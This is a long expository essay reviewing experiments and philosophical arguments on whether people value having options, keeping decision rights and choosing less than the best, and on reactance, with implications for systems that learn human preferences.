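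An answer counts as a sign of intrinsic value if the participant thinks that one plan offers more freedom, that its best hospital is no better than the other plan's, and that it is still the better plan. The average participant faced about seven comparisons that met the first two conditions and preferred the plan with more freedom in 48% of them. Ferreira and colleagues emphasize that 85% of participants made this choice at least once, and 34% made it at least once even when they thought the other plan had the better top hospital.

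The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who answered seven such cases at random, choosing from the three possible answers about the better plan, would show "intrinsic value" at least once 94% of the time. The 48% is more informative, since random answers would give 33%. Ferreira and colleagues also found the answers fairly consistent. In most of their checks, at least 73% of the people who favoured freedom in a demanding comparison also did so in an easier one.

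The answers to individual comparisons give a better picture of what people think:

| Difference between the plans (staff, comfort) | Longer list offers more freedom | Longer list is the better plan | Shorter list is the better plan | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (71, 89) to a list with only (80, 75) | 79% | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Adds a mediocre hospital (60, 60) to two good ones | 64% | 36% | 19% | 46% |
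| Adds a terrible hospital (20, 30) to two good ones | 55% | 25% | 28% | 48% |
| Adds (71, 89) to a list that includes (95, 95) | 68% | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| Three poor or middling hospitals against one at (81, 92) | 69% | 16% | 73% | 12% |

A preference for flexibility could explain the first row, since a patient might come to care more about comfort. It can't explain why 36% preferred the plan with an extra mediocre hospital, which was worse than the other two for both staff and comfort. Across all the comparisons that flexibility couldn't explain, participants favoured freedom 40% of the time.

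The results for the terrible hospital are harder to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues report signs of intrinsic value in almost half of the relevant cases, or about 1,660 answers. But only about 1,200 people in the whole sample preferred the longer list, so at least 450 of those answers must have come from people who said that the shorter list offered more freedom and was also the better plan. They may have seen the terrible hospital as a danger or answered carelessly, but either way they weren't showing that they valued an extra option.

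Ferreira and colleagues also worked out which ranking rule best matched each person's answers. Some version of counting was followed by 68% of people when they judged freedom, but by only 16% when they judged which plan was better overall. For those overall judgments, 37% followed indirect utility or a closely related rule. Most people seem to agree with Pattanaik and Xu about what freedom is, but not that more of it always makes someone better off. The pattern was similar in every country. After adjusting for differences between the samples, the average number of answers that favoured freedom ranged from 2.9 in France to 4.0 in Turkey.

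The survey is limited evidence of what people want for themselves, because participants judged plans for two imaginary strangers and gave up nothing for a longer list. The question about freedom always came before the question about which plan was better, on the same screen, which may have prompted participants to give freedom weight. Participants may also have assumed that a longer list would include a hospital closer to home. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain a preference for including the terrible hospital, but it could explain some of the other answers. No list had more than three hospitals, so the survey doesn't show whether Maya would mind losing forty from a list of fifty.

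The published study therefore describes its results mainly as policy preferences. The results are still useful to anyone who designs menus for others, because they suggest that many people think a longer list can be better even when it leads to the same choice. Ferreira and colleagues leave the question of whether people would pay for such a list themselves to future research.

### When people want fewer options

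Sometimes people would pay for a shorter menu. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model of this in 2001, in which an option can do harm merely by being tempting:

V(A) = max [u(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

Here u(x) is how much the person values an option on reflection, and t(x) is how tempting it is. Suppose salad has a value of 10 and a temptation of 0, while cake has a value of 4 and a temptation of 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10. If the menu also offers cake, the person still eats the salad, because 10 is more than 4 + 5, but the menu is worth only 5 because the person has to resist the cake. This loss remains even if we can predict perfectly that the person will eat the salad. Options that people never take can therefore have negative value as well as positive value.

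Séverine Toussaert tested the model in 2018 with a tedious task and the temptation to read a story instead of concentrating. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the hospital study, reports that more than a quarter of her participants preferred to have the temptation removed. Nearly all of those who still faced the temptation resisted it, as they had expected to. They had wanted a shorter menu because resisting was unpleasant.

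People may also prefer fewer options because they fear making a mistake. In a 2020 experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, who also co-wrote the hospital study, people valued a menu less than their favourite option on it. This contradicts both counting and indirect utility, but worry about choosing badly from a longer menu would explain it.

The two results may be compatible. Ferreira and colleagues point out that people in the 2020 experiment limited their own choices, whereas in the survey an insurer limited other people's choices. Maya might happily filter fifty hotels down to ten herself and still object when the website does it for her. Part of her complaint would then be about who controls the list. Other experiments have found that people will pay to keep control of a decision.

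Large menus may also be tiring. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a shop offered tastings of either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the small display went on to buy jam, compared with 3% at the large one. Psychologists call this choice overload. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in 2010, they found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results and concluded that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people don't know what they like, or they intend to choose rather than just browse.

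The later analysis explains the differences between studies better than a general claim that more choice is bad or harmless. It also suggests that a website could often help Maya by sorting its fifty hotels well, without removing any.

People who choose a shorter menu may still place intrinsic value on options. Someone who gains 2 points from having more choice but loses 5 to temptation or effort will pick the shorter menu, and so will someone who gains nothing from choice and loses 3. To tell these two people apart, a researcher would have to measure the effects of temptation and effort separately or remove them, for example by offering a long list with the person's favourite already marked at the top.

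Some people keep options open even when it costs them money. In 2004 Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely described a computer game in which players had a limited number of clicks and earned money by clicking inside three rooms. In one version, the door to a room shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere, and eventually disappeared. Players kept going back to save doors they had little interest in, and earned less as a result. They did so even when they knew what each room was likely to pay, so uncertainty about the payoffs doesn't explain it.

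This looks like the intrinsic value that remains when there is nothing to insure against. But Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggested that players mainly disliked losing an option, rather than wanting a flexible menu. The same may be true of Maya. She might not have minded if the website had shown her only ten hotels from the start and honestly told her that it had left out forty worse ones.

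## The value of deciding for oneself

Ben, the traveller who wanted to book his own hotel, didn't mind a short list as long as he had the decision right, which is the authority to make a given choice. He and his travel agent can look at the same two hotels, but only one of them gets to pick, so a formula that depends only on the available options can't represent what he wants.

Economists have mostly treated decision rights as a means to better results. Ben, for example, may know his tastes better than the agent does, or suspect that the agent earns a commission on one of the hotels. To test whether he also values deciding for its own sake, a researcher has to work out how much he values the results, then see whether he would accept worse results to keep making the decision himself.

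### Putting a price on control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to do this with a game for two players, a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project and can hand it over to the agent. The game works like this:

1. Each player privately chooses one of two versions of the project. In one round, the principal's favourite version pays her 220 points and the agent 190 if it succeeds, and the agent's favourite reverses those amounts. Failure pays each of them 100.
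2. Each player also chooses an effort level of up to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project will succeed. Effort costs 0.01 × effort² points, and only the player who ends up running the project pays for it.
3. The principal names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, without knowing what the agent has chosen.
4. If the agent's effort reaches that minimum, the agent's choices take effect. Otherwise the principal's do.

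The minimum effort a principal sets reveals the point at which she doesn't mind who decides. Suppose a principal, Nora, would be equally happy to keep control or to delegate to an agent with an effort of 40. If she set the minimum at 30, she might have to delegate to an agent with an effort of 35 and end up worse off. If she set it at 50, she might miss a better result from an agent with an effort of 45. Her best choice is therefore 40, whatever she expects the agent to do.

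If Nora cares only about her average earnings, her own best effort is 60, which costs her 36 points. These are her prospects:

| | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora keeps control, with an effort of 60 | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| She delegates to an agent with an effort of 40 | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| She delegates to an agent with an effort of 60 | 190 | 100 | 154 |

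If she sets the minimum at 40, she puts no value on control itself, because she earns 136 points on average either way. If she sets it at 60, she is treating 136 points with control as equal to 154 without it, so control must be worth 18 points to her.

Real people also care about risk, so comparing averages isn't enough. Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's own choices into two lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs from keeping the decision, and the delegation lottery had the payoffs from handing it to an agent who only just met the minimum. The instructions for this part didn't mention the earlier game. For each lottery, principals stated their certainty equivalent, which is the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing. The lotteries paid a second participant too, as the game had, so that any concern for the other player's earnings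 would affect both parts alike. At the point of indifference:

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery

For Nora, that is 136 + 18 = 154. An algorithm given only her answers about the lotteries would infer that she ought to delegate. This is one reason to consider a design like this when collecting training data.

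On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. The gap appeared consistently across ten versions of the game with different payoffs and costs, and people who put a high value on control in one version tended to do so in the others. The gap also grew with the stakes, so people weren't giving up a fixed sum for the pleasure of choosing.

Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation, because effort in this game is just a number players choose, so they have no skill to overrate. Distrust of the agent doesn't fit well either. Distrust should matter most when the two players want different things, but Bartling and colleagues found that players valued control more when their interests were more closely aligned.

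Confusion is harder to rule out. Some principals may have set a high minimum to make the agent work harder, not realizing that the agent never saw the number. This misunderstanding would make them seem to value control even if they didn't.

A later study with the same main title gives some reason to worry about this. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with individuals and found no significant difference from the original results. They also asked pairs to act as a single principal and settle their choices in an online chat. On average, pairs valued control about as much as individuals did. But pairs who communicated well and agreed put little or no value on it, while those who clashed valued it about twice as much as individuals.

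A good discussion may help people notice that their minimum is too high, in which case part of the 16.7% is a mistake. But Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs afterwards, using the chats and a questionnaire, so they can't show that the quality of the discussion made the difference. People who insist on control may also be harder to agree with.

### What people want from control

A person might keep a decision to avoid interference from others, to have power over them, or simply to see their own decision carried out. In an experiment before their hospital survey, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives by changing who the agent was. Some of their 274 principals in France and Japan played with a human agent, and others played with a computer program. In some sessions, the program chose on behalf of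 a human who had no say.

| Who would decide if the principal delegated | Value of control in France (points) | Value of control in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A program acting for a person | 42 | 31 |
| A program alone | 37 | 41 |

If people dislike interference from others, they should value control more when the other party is a person than when it is a program acting for a person. They valued it about the same in France and less in Japan. If people want power, they should value control more when another person's earnings depend on it, but the difference was small in France and negative in Japan. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level.

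The principals still valued control at about 40 points when no other person was involved. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to self-reliance, the desire to implement one's own decision. They had expected all three motives to matter.

"Self-reliance" is an imprecise name for this value, because it covers everything that remains when there is no other person in the game, including any confusion about the rules. Ferreira and colleagues did rule out some alternative explanations. Their results held after they adjusted for each participant's illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events. In extra sessions, they found no sign that people were merely avoiding the program's randomness.

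Each group had only 41 to 58 principals, so a modest preference for independence could have gone undetected. Using a different design, Neri and Rommeswinkel found in 2017 that independence mattered but power did not. The two experiments agree about power, but they don't settle whether independence matters.

*Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control* (Estache, Foucart and Georgalos, 2025) suggests that people mind depending on a particular person more than they mind giving up control. Participants solved tasks and chose whether to be paid for their own answer, a partner's answer, or one of the two picked at random. They preferred their own answer to the partner's, but not to the random pick. However, the random pick still used their own answer half the time, so it was only partial delegation.

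### Betting on one's own answer

Most decisions outside the laboratory involve skill, and people may keep a decision for themselves because they think they will make it better than someone else would. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants to bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer. Participants separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Someone who thinks her own answer has a 60% chance of being right and her partner's has a 70% chance should bet on her partner's if she only wants the money.

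Judging by these estimates, people who wanted to earn as much as possible would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but the participants did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to control their own payoff.

This comparison accounts for overconfidence, which would lead a person to bet on herself even if she cared only about money. An earlier version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), also found that participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people with accurate beliefs who wanted only to maximize their earnings. Overconfidence explained some of this difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

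Even that division is uncertain. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that people who like betting on themselves may overstate their chances when an experimenter pays them according to their performance. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore reflect a taste for control. People may also overstate their chances because they enjoy thinking well of themselves, which has nothing to do with who decides.

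### Handing decisions to an algorithm

People often refuse to use an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, especially after learning that it makes mistakes. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did. They delegated more readily to the AI than to the person, so a special distrust of AI can't explain their reluctance.

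Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people want to make their own decisions. Overconfidence is a serious alternative explanation for their reluctance to delegate, since people told that an agent is better on average may think they are exceptions. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study of hiring by Marie-Pierre Dargnies and colleagues in which managers overestimated their own ability and delegated more after feedback on their errors. The survey also reports that feedback on performance makes people rely more on AI but rarely removes their desire for control. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain only part of the reluctance to delegate.

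In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and performed better as a result, if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that their participants wanted some control over the forecast rather than more of it, whereas someone who thought they could correct the algorithm's errors should want as much control as possible. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on what its title calls "preferences for authorship", interprets the result as a wish to have at least a small effect on the outcome. Ruth, whose earnings made no difference under the top-up AI, might have settled for a small effect too. But the result doesn't prove that authorship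 has intrinsic value, because people may wrongly expect even a tiny adjustment to improve the forecast.

In an experiment where participants chose between lotteries, Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a fourth economist found that people were, perhaps surprisingly, less willing to delegate to an algorithm that learned their preferences than to one that ignored them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximized expected value, meaning the average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one that used their previous choices to work out what they would choose, while avoiding obviously bad options.

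If the second algorithm worked perfectly, it would give people the lotteries they would have chosen themselves, so refusing it would look like a pure preference for deciding. But people who put a high value on deciding should have been just as reluctant to use the algorithm that maximized expected value, and most of them weren't. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm that maximized expected value helps with arithmetic, while the second algorithm does something people can already do. Participants may also have found the second algorithm's method vague or disliked having a machine predict them.

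Suraci and colleagues ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause of the difference. That weakens the explanation that the imitator simply misjudged people's tastes. Trust may still have played some part, because after an algorithm earned them nothing, people became more likely to abandon it only if it was the imitator.

### How much control is worth in different decisions

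In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) compared how much people value control with how much they value better results. In three experiments with about 210 people each, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they preferred a human expert or an algorithm. Each adviser either made the decision automatically or left the final say to the participant. The expected return on investments was 3% or 21%, and the adviser's dating matches were 75% or 95% accurate.

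| Decision | How far better results raised the algorithm's rating | How far a final say raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imaginary date | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

People cared little about control when choosing investments, but they cared about it more than accuracy when choosing dates. This is partly because the benefits differed in size: a sevenfold increase in profit is much larger than a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95%. But the effect of control was also more than three times as large for dating as for the imaginary investment. Schaap and colleagues suggest that people care more about control when there is no clear standard for a good result and when the decision touches on their identity.

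Having the final say is also useful apart from the intrinsic value of choosing. Someone who can turn down a match can avoid an evening with the wrong person, which a matching system can't guarantee unless it is 100% accurate. By contrast, few people would feel strongly about who invests £1 for them. The experiments show that people weigh control against results differently in different settings, but they don't measure how much of the weight given to control is intrinsic, because they have no equivalent of Bartling and colleagues' second stage.

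Responsibility can make people either keep a decision or give it away. Irlenbusch cites research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more reluctant to follow an algorithm because they felt accountable for the consequences of bad advice. But in experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants facing a moral choice with real donations at stake delegated it more often to an AI than to another person, apparently to shift responsibility. This can work, since Feier and colleagues found that people judged a delegator more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed, but not if a human agent had.

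Deciding can therefore be a burden in itself, just as an extra option can. A person who hands an unpleasant choice to a machine may still value making decisions in general. If a system's only data is that they delegated, it can't infer whether they wanted a better result, less work or someone else to blame.

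## Choosing less than the best on purpose

Elena, the traveller who asked for any clean room near the station, was annoyed when her agent found her the finest room in town for the same price. Suppose she looks at both rooms, agrees that the fine one is nicer, and books the plain one anyway. A familiar argument from economics implies that she can't really have chosen the worse room:

1. If someone knows their options and deliberately picks one, they prefer it to the others.
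2. An option is worse by someone's own lights only if they prefer another option that they could have had.
3. So nobody knowingly and deliberately chooses an option that is worse by their own lights.

The first premise has two readings. If "prefer" only means "choose", the premise is true by definition, even for a smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing not to. If "prefer" means "judge to be better", the premise is a claim about psychology, and the smoker looks like a counterexample.

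Unlike the smoker, Elena has no regrets. Her best reply is to accept the conclusion and point out that little follows from it. A room can be worse by her standards for rooms, such as comfort and quiet, and still be the reasonable one for her to take. The argument is about what she prefers all things considered, but a travel agent or a reward model usually has only a ranking of rooms. Even if she always chooses what she most prefers, that ranking may not reflect her overall preference.

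The reply leaves a harder problem, which is that Elena may not be choosing less than the best. If she always takes the plain room for some further benefit, the observer has just missed that benefit.

### One booking, five explanations

Suppose a booking site scores a fine room 9 and a plain room 7, and Elena books the plain one. Her booking has at least five possible explanations, and she would react differently depending on which is true if the agent later offered to swap the rooms at no cost or trouble to her.

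| Explanation | What happened | Her answer to a free swap |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She meant to book the fine room and clicked on the wrong one | Yes |
| Ignorance | The fine room was on a page she never opened | Yes |
| Saving effort | She stopped looking once she had found an acceptable room | Yes |
| A good the observer left out | The plain room is next door to a colleague she has to work with | No, unless the colleague moves |
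| Declining to maximize | She would have enjoyed the fine room more, but the plain one was enough | No |

The noisily rational model treats each of the five bookings as the same mistake, with a 12% chance of happening. If Elena booked the plain room every time, a learner using that model would infer that she found plain rooms better. That inference would predict her bookings but misdescribe her reasons.

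Offering the swap separates the first three explanations from the last two, but the last two are harder to tell apart from each other. An observer can move the colleague, hide the booking from Elena's employer, and rule out some other motive, but there is always another possible benefit to check.

Tucker calls choosing an option worse than another available one "submaximizing". According to Tucker, philosophers generally agree that people who don't know all their options can appropriately take the best one they know of, if it is good enough. But philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reasonably do what Elena does in the last row.

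### Two kinds of satisficing

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough without seeking the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people with limited time, knowledge and computing power make decisions. They set a threshold and take the first option that meets it.

Someone can use such a threshold to do as well as possible overall. Suppose that rooms score anywhere from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and that reading another listing takes effort that Elena counts as a loss of 0.2 points. If the best room she has found so far scores t, one more listing will improve on it by an average of (10 − t)²/20 points. At t = 8 that is 0.2 points, which equals the loss from reading the listing, so she should take the first room that scores 8 or more. If the loss were only 0.05 points, her threshold should rise to 9. If reading took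 no effort, she should read every listing.

Simon thought that people can rarely do such calculations, since they don't know what they haven't yet seen. They use a rough threshold instead, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they aren't. Whether people calculate or use a threshold, a helper that searches without any effort on their part removes the reason to stop early, much as a perfect forecast removed the need for Omar's second flask. If Elena were satisficing only in Simon's sense, she would have been grateful for her agent's help.

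The philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger claim, that moderation can be reasonable even when the better option has no drawbacks. In one of his examples, an office worker has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. The worker would enjoy a free snack that is within reach, and isn't dieting or too busy to eat, but turns it down because they are already satisfied.

Philip Pettit replied in a joint symposium, Pettit and Slote's *Satisficing consequentialism* (1984). He accepted that there can be good reasons for a policy of satisficing, but held that it is irrational to prefer such a policy without one. "It was good enough" explains why Elena took the plain room over sleeping in the station, but not why she took it over the fine room, which was also good enough and nicer. If she answers that people who are always looking for something better rarely enjoy what they have, she is giving a reason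 to think that moderation will make her happier in the long run, which would mean she is maximizing after all.

Slote's defenders can say that this demand begs the question. Pettit assumes that people must always justify turning down a better option, but the worker who ignores the snack doesn't seem to owe anyone a justification. That seems right about snacks, though it is hard to extend to everything. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka argues that the appeal of a formal principle often depends on the values it applies to. He finds one form of satisficing, which requires only that things reach a certain absolute level, very attractive for subjective values like the worker's contentment. A violinist who could easily play better but doesn't bother is harder to defend if what matters is excellence.

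In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of moral satisficing, which requires people only to bring about good enough results, lets someone bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. For example, a bare "good enough" rule would let Elena not only turn down the hotel upgrade but also have it cancelled if she had already received it. This is a serious objection when other people would be worse off, but when Elena would lose only her own comfort, cancelling the upgrade is merely odd.

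Pettit may well be right about rationality, but a system that learns preferences only needs to know whether some people turn down free improvements and would object if a helper overruled them. Slote's examples make it plausible that some people do, but they are about imaginary people and don't show how common the attitude is.

### The medium slice

Politeness is a clearer case of a good that the observer leaves out. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, discusses a guest who prefers more cake to less but doesn't want to take the largest slice. The guest takes the medium slice when offered small, medium and large, but takes the small one when offered only small and medium.

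No fixed ranking of the slices fits both choices, because the first requires medium to rank above small and the second requires the reverse. Adding noise doesn't help, because a model with one score per slice must still make the same one of these two slices more likely on both plates. The guest's choices break Chernoff's condition, under which an option rejected from a menu should not be chosen after more options are added. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) describes this condition as the weakest of the standard consistency conditions in economics.

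A ranking that includes what it means to take a slice does fit. Give the slices 1, 2 and 3 points for size, and subtract 2.5 points for taking the largest one on the plate:

| Slice | Three slices on the plate | Two slices on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Large | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | Not available |

The guest now takes the highest-scoring option both times. The cake is the same, but "medium slice" now counts as two options, one modest and one greedy.

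Sen also argues that preferences can depend on who does the choosing. At a garden party, a guest may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to rush over and claim it. A helper could therefore serve the polite guest well by cutting the cake and handing over the large slice. Elena also passes over the best option when she chooses for herself, but being given it annoyed her.

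### What a richer description costs

The repair adds a fact about the menu to the description of each slice, and the method doesn't limit how many such facts an observer may add. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the extreme case, where the description of an option includes the entire menu. "The medium slice from a plate of three" and "the medium slice from a plate of two" are then different options. No option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Someone who rolled a die once for each kind of plate and stuck to the result would count as perfectly consistent. The observer also couldn't use this person's choices from plates of two and three to predict what they would take from a plate of four.

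The argument that choosing less than the best on purpose is incoherent has the same problem. Its defenders can answer any counterexample by adding details to the description until the chosen option is the best one. But if they can add anything, the claim that people choose what they most prefer is compatible with every possible choice.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this by requiring the observer to specify which differences between menus matter. For the polite guest, the only relevant fact is whether a slice is the largest available. Taking the medium slice then counts as the same act from a plate of three as from a plate of four, since both plates have a bigger slice. If the guest took the small slice from the plate of four, the choices would be inconsistent even under the richer description, and the observer would have to give up this account of politeness.

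Bossert and Suzumura (2008) offer a simpler solution in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. They first remove the options that a social norm forbids, then look for an ordinary ranking of the rest. If the norm forbids taking the largest slice, a person can choose small or medium from the plate of three, but only small from the plate of two. Medium can then rank above small in both cases. But this works only for people who never break the norm. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues object, someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, yet politely leave the last pear. Subtracting points for rude options instead of forbidding them allows for such a person.

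All these repairs depend on knowing the person's motive, and different motives can produce the same pattern of choices. In a story from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on games and decisions, a diner orders fish from a menu of fish and steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The choices break Chernoff's condition just as the polite guest's do, but the diner switches because they infer that a restaurant that serves snails can probably cook a steak well. A helper that already knew how good the kitchen was could tell the diner, but no information about cake would change what the polite guest wants.

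Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree, even though their own framework can make the guest's choices consistent.

### Varying one's choices deliberately

People also depart from a fixed ranking when they face the same options again and choose differently. The usual explanations are that their tastes changed or that they made a mistake. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) tested whether some of this variation is deliberate.

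In one experiment, 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries. One pair set an equal chance of $0.50 or $4.50 against a safer lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. In one part of the experiment, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one of them. In another part, each question appeared three times in a row, and 71% of the students varied their answers even though they knew about the repetition in advance. They did so almost exclusively when neither lottery was clearly better.

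When Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers to a question repeated in a row said that they had done it on purpose. Forgetting can't explain these changes, which happened within seconds. The students also didn't seem to be rethinking the question, since they typically spent seven seconds on a hard question the first time and about two on each repeat. At some points they could pay five cents to settle a choice with a simulated coin flip, and 29% did so at least once. The behaviour persisted with larger stakes, as 13 of 26 students in a separate session with prizes of up to $45 varied their answers to a single question asked three times.

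Expected utility theory gives no reason to vary choices on purpose. If one lottery is worth 10 to a student and the other 8, tossing a coin between them is worth 9, so mixing can never beat always taking the better one. But most of the students who varied on purpose seem to have thought that a mixture was better than either lottery alone, not that they were settling for less. About 70% of them talked about hedging or the riskiness of the options, and more than 40% mentioned improving their earnings. Only 10–12% wanted to hand over the decision. Some may have been confused, because only one randomly chosen round counted for payment and they couldn't build up a balanced portfolio across the repeats.

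The experiment is therefore better evidence against treating all variation as error than for Slote's kind of moderation. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out tastes that actually change from one question to the next. Later work is divided. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested rival explanations of why people choose mixtures in an experiment designed to separate them. Ordinary randomness in choice accounted for most of the results, and a real taste for mixing accounted for only a small share.

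### When a simple measure takes over

Someone may also turn down the top-scoring option because they don't want to decide by score. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a simple measure can displace the richer values it was supposed to serve. A person with subtle or unsettled values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to rely mainly on that version when making decisions.

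Nguyen's first example is a couple, John and Shelley, who took their Fitbits, which count steps, on a holiday in Europe with an old friend. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their step count was clear and always there, but they had no such measure for art or friendship.

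He also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, since one school might specialize in research and another in serving poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some were responding to employers who cared about rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about the rankings themselves.

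People can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone can aim for a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether they feel healthier, and drop the target if they don't. They are still judging the target by their own idea of health. In a less obvious kind of capture, people go on describing their values as before but decide every practical question by the measure. For example, an academic who still claims to love wisdom may judge each article by its citations.

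Nguyen argues that people do better when they can adjust their values in response to how their lives are going. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and doing them as gracefully as he could, and he came home rested and happy. He was now choosing climbs that were worse by the difficulty scale but better by what he had learned to care about, so this is another case of a good that the measure left out.

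One objection is that people often want to be captured, as when they buy a Fitbit because they know the numbers will motivate them to exercise. Nguyen accepts this and doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. He thinks a shared, standardized measure can be worth its drawbacks where many people have to coordinate, as in cutting carbon emissions. His case for shaping one's own values is also instrumental, because he argues that doing so produces values that fit better. He is undecided about whether control over one's values is good in itself.

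A measure fitted to each person might solve the problem of standardization, but a system that learned such a measure from behaviour would still need to know whether capture had already happened. Without knowing that, it would watch John and Shelley on holiday and wrongly conclude that they didn't much care for opera.

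## Reactance: resisting pressure on one's choices

Daniel, the traveller who disliked the website's countdown clock, took the same room he would have taken without it. But people sometimes turn down an option they would otherwise have picked, because someone pushed them towards it. To explain this, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel a threat to their freedom become motivated to restore it. He called this motive reactance.

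### Brehm's theory

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, set out the theory in four steps:

1. A person believes that they are free to do something. They have to know about the option and feel capable of taking it.
2. Something removes that freedom or makes it harder to use. A ban can do this, but so can advice, or a favour that the person feels they have to return.
3. The threat arouses reactance, an unpleasant urge to get the freedom back.
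4. The person tries to restore the freedom by doing the forbidden thing, or the opposite of what someone told them to do. If they can't, they may encourage others to do it or turn against whoever made the threat.

In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) retell one of Brehm's examples. Mr Smith often plays golf on Sunday afternoons, though he sometimes potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He now wants to stay in his workshop, even though golf is no different and he might well have played if she had said nothing.

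Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and the threat seems more severe. People also react more strongly to a boss's order than to an impersonal obstacle, such as a shop running out of an ice cream flavour. Brehm expected reactance to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but Rosenberg and colleagues found little research on this, and one of the few studies didn't support his prediction.

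How people react to a restriction can also depend on the reasons for it and how certain it is. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes research in which people imagined that someone had stopped them from viewing a flat they might want to rent. Their heart rates rose immediately if the refusal seemed inappropriate, but only after a delay if they heard good reasons for it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that people resisted a restriction that might not take effect, but rationalized one that definitely would.

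Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from defiant behaviour. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen introduced a measure of reactance to persuasive messages. People rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated a message makes them feel. They also write down their thoughts, and raters count the negative ones. The best-fitting statistical model treated anger and negative thoughts as a single reaction. Separate questions measure how much people perceive a threat to their freedom, for example by asking whether the message tried to make a decision for them.

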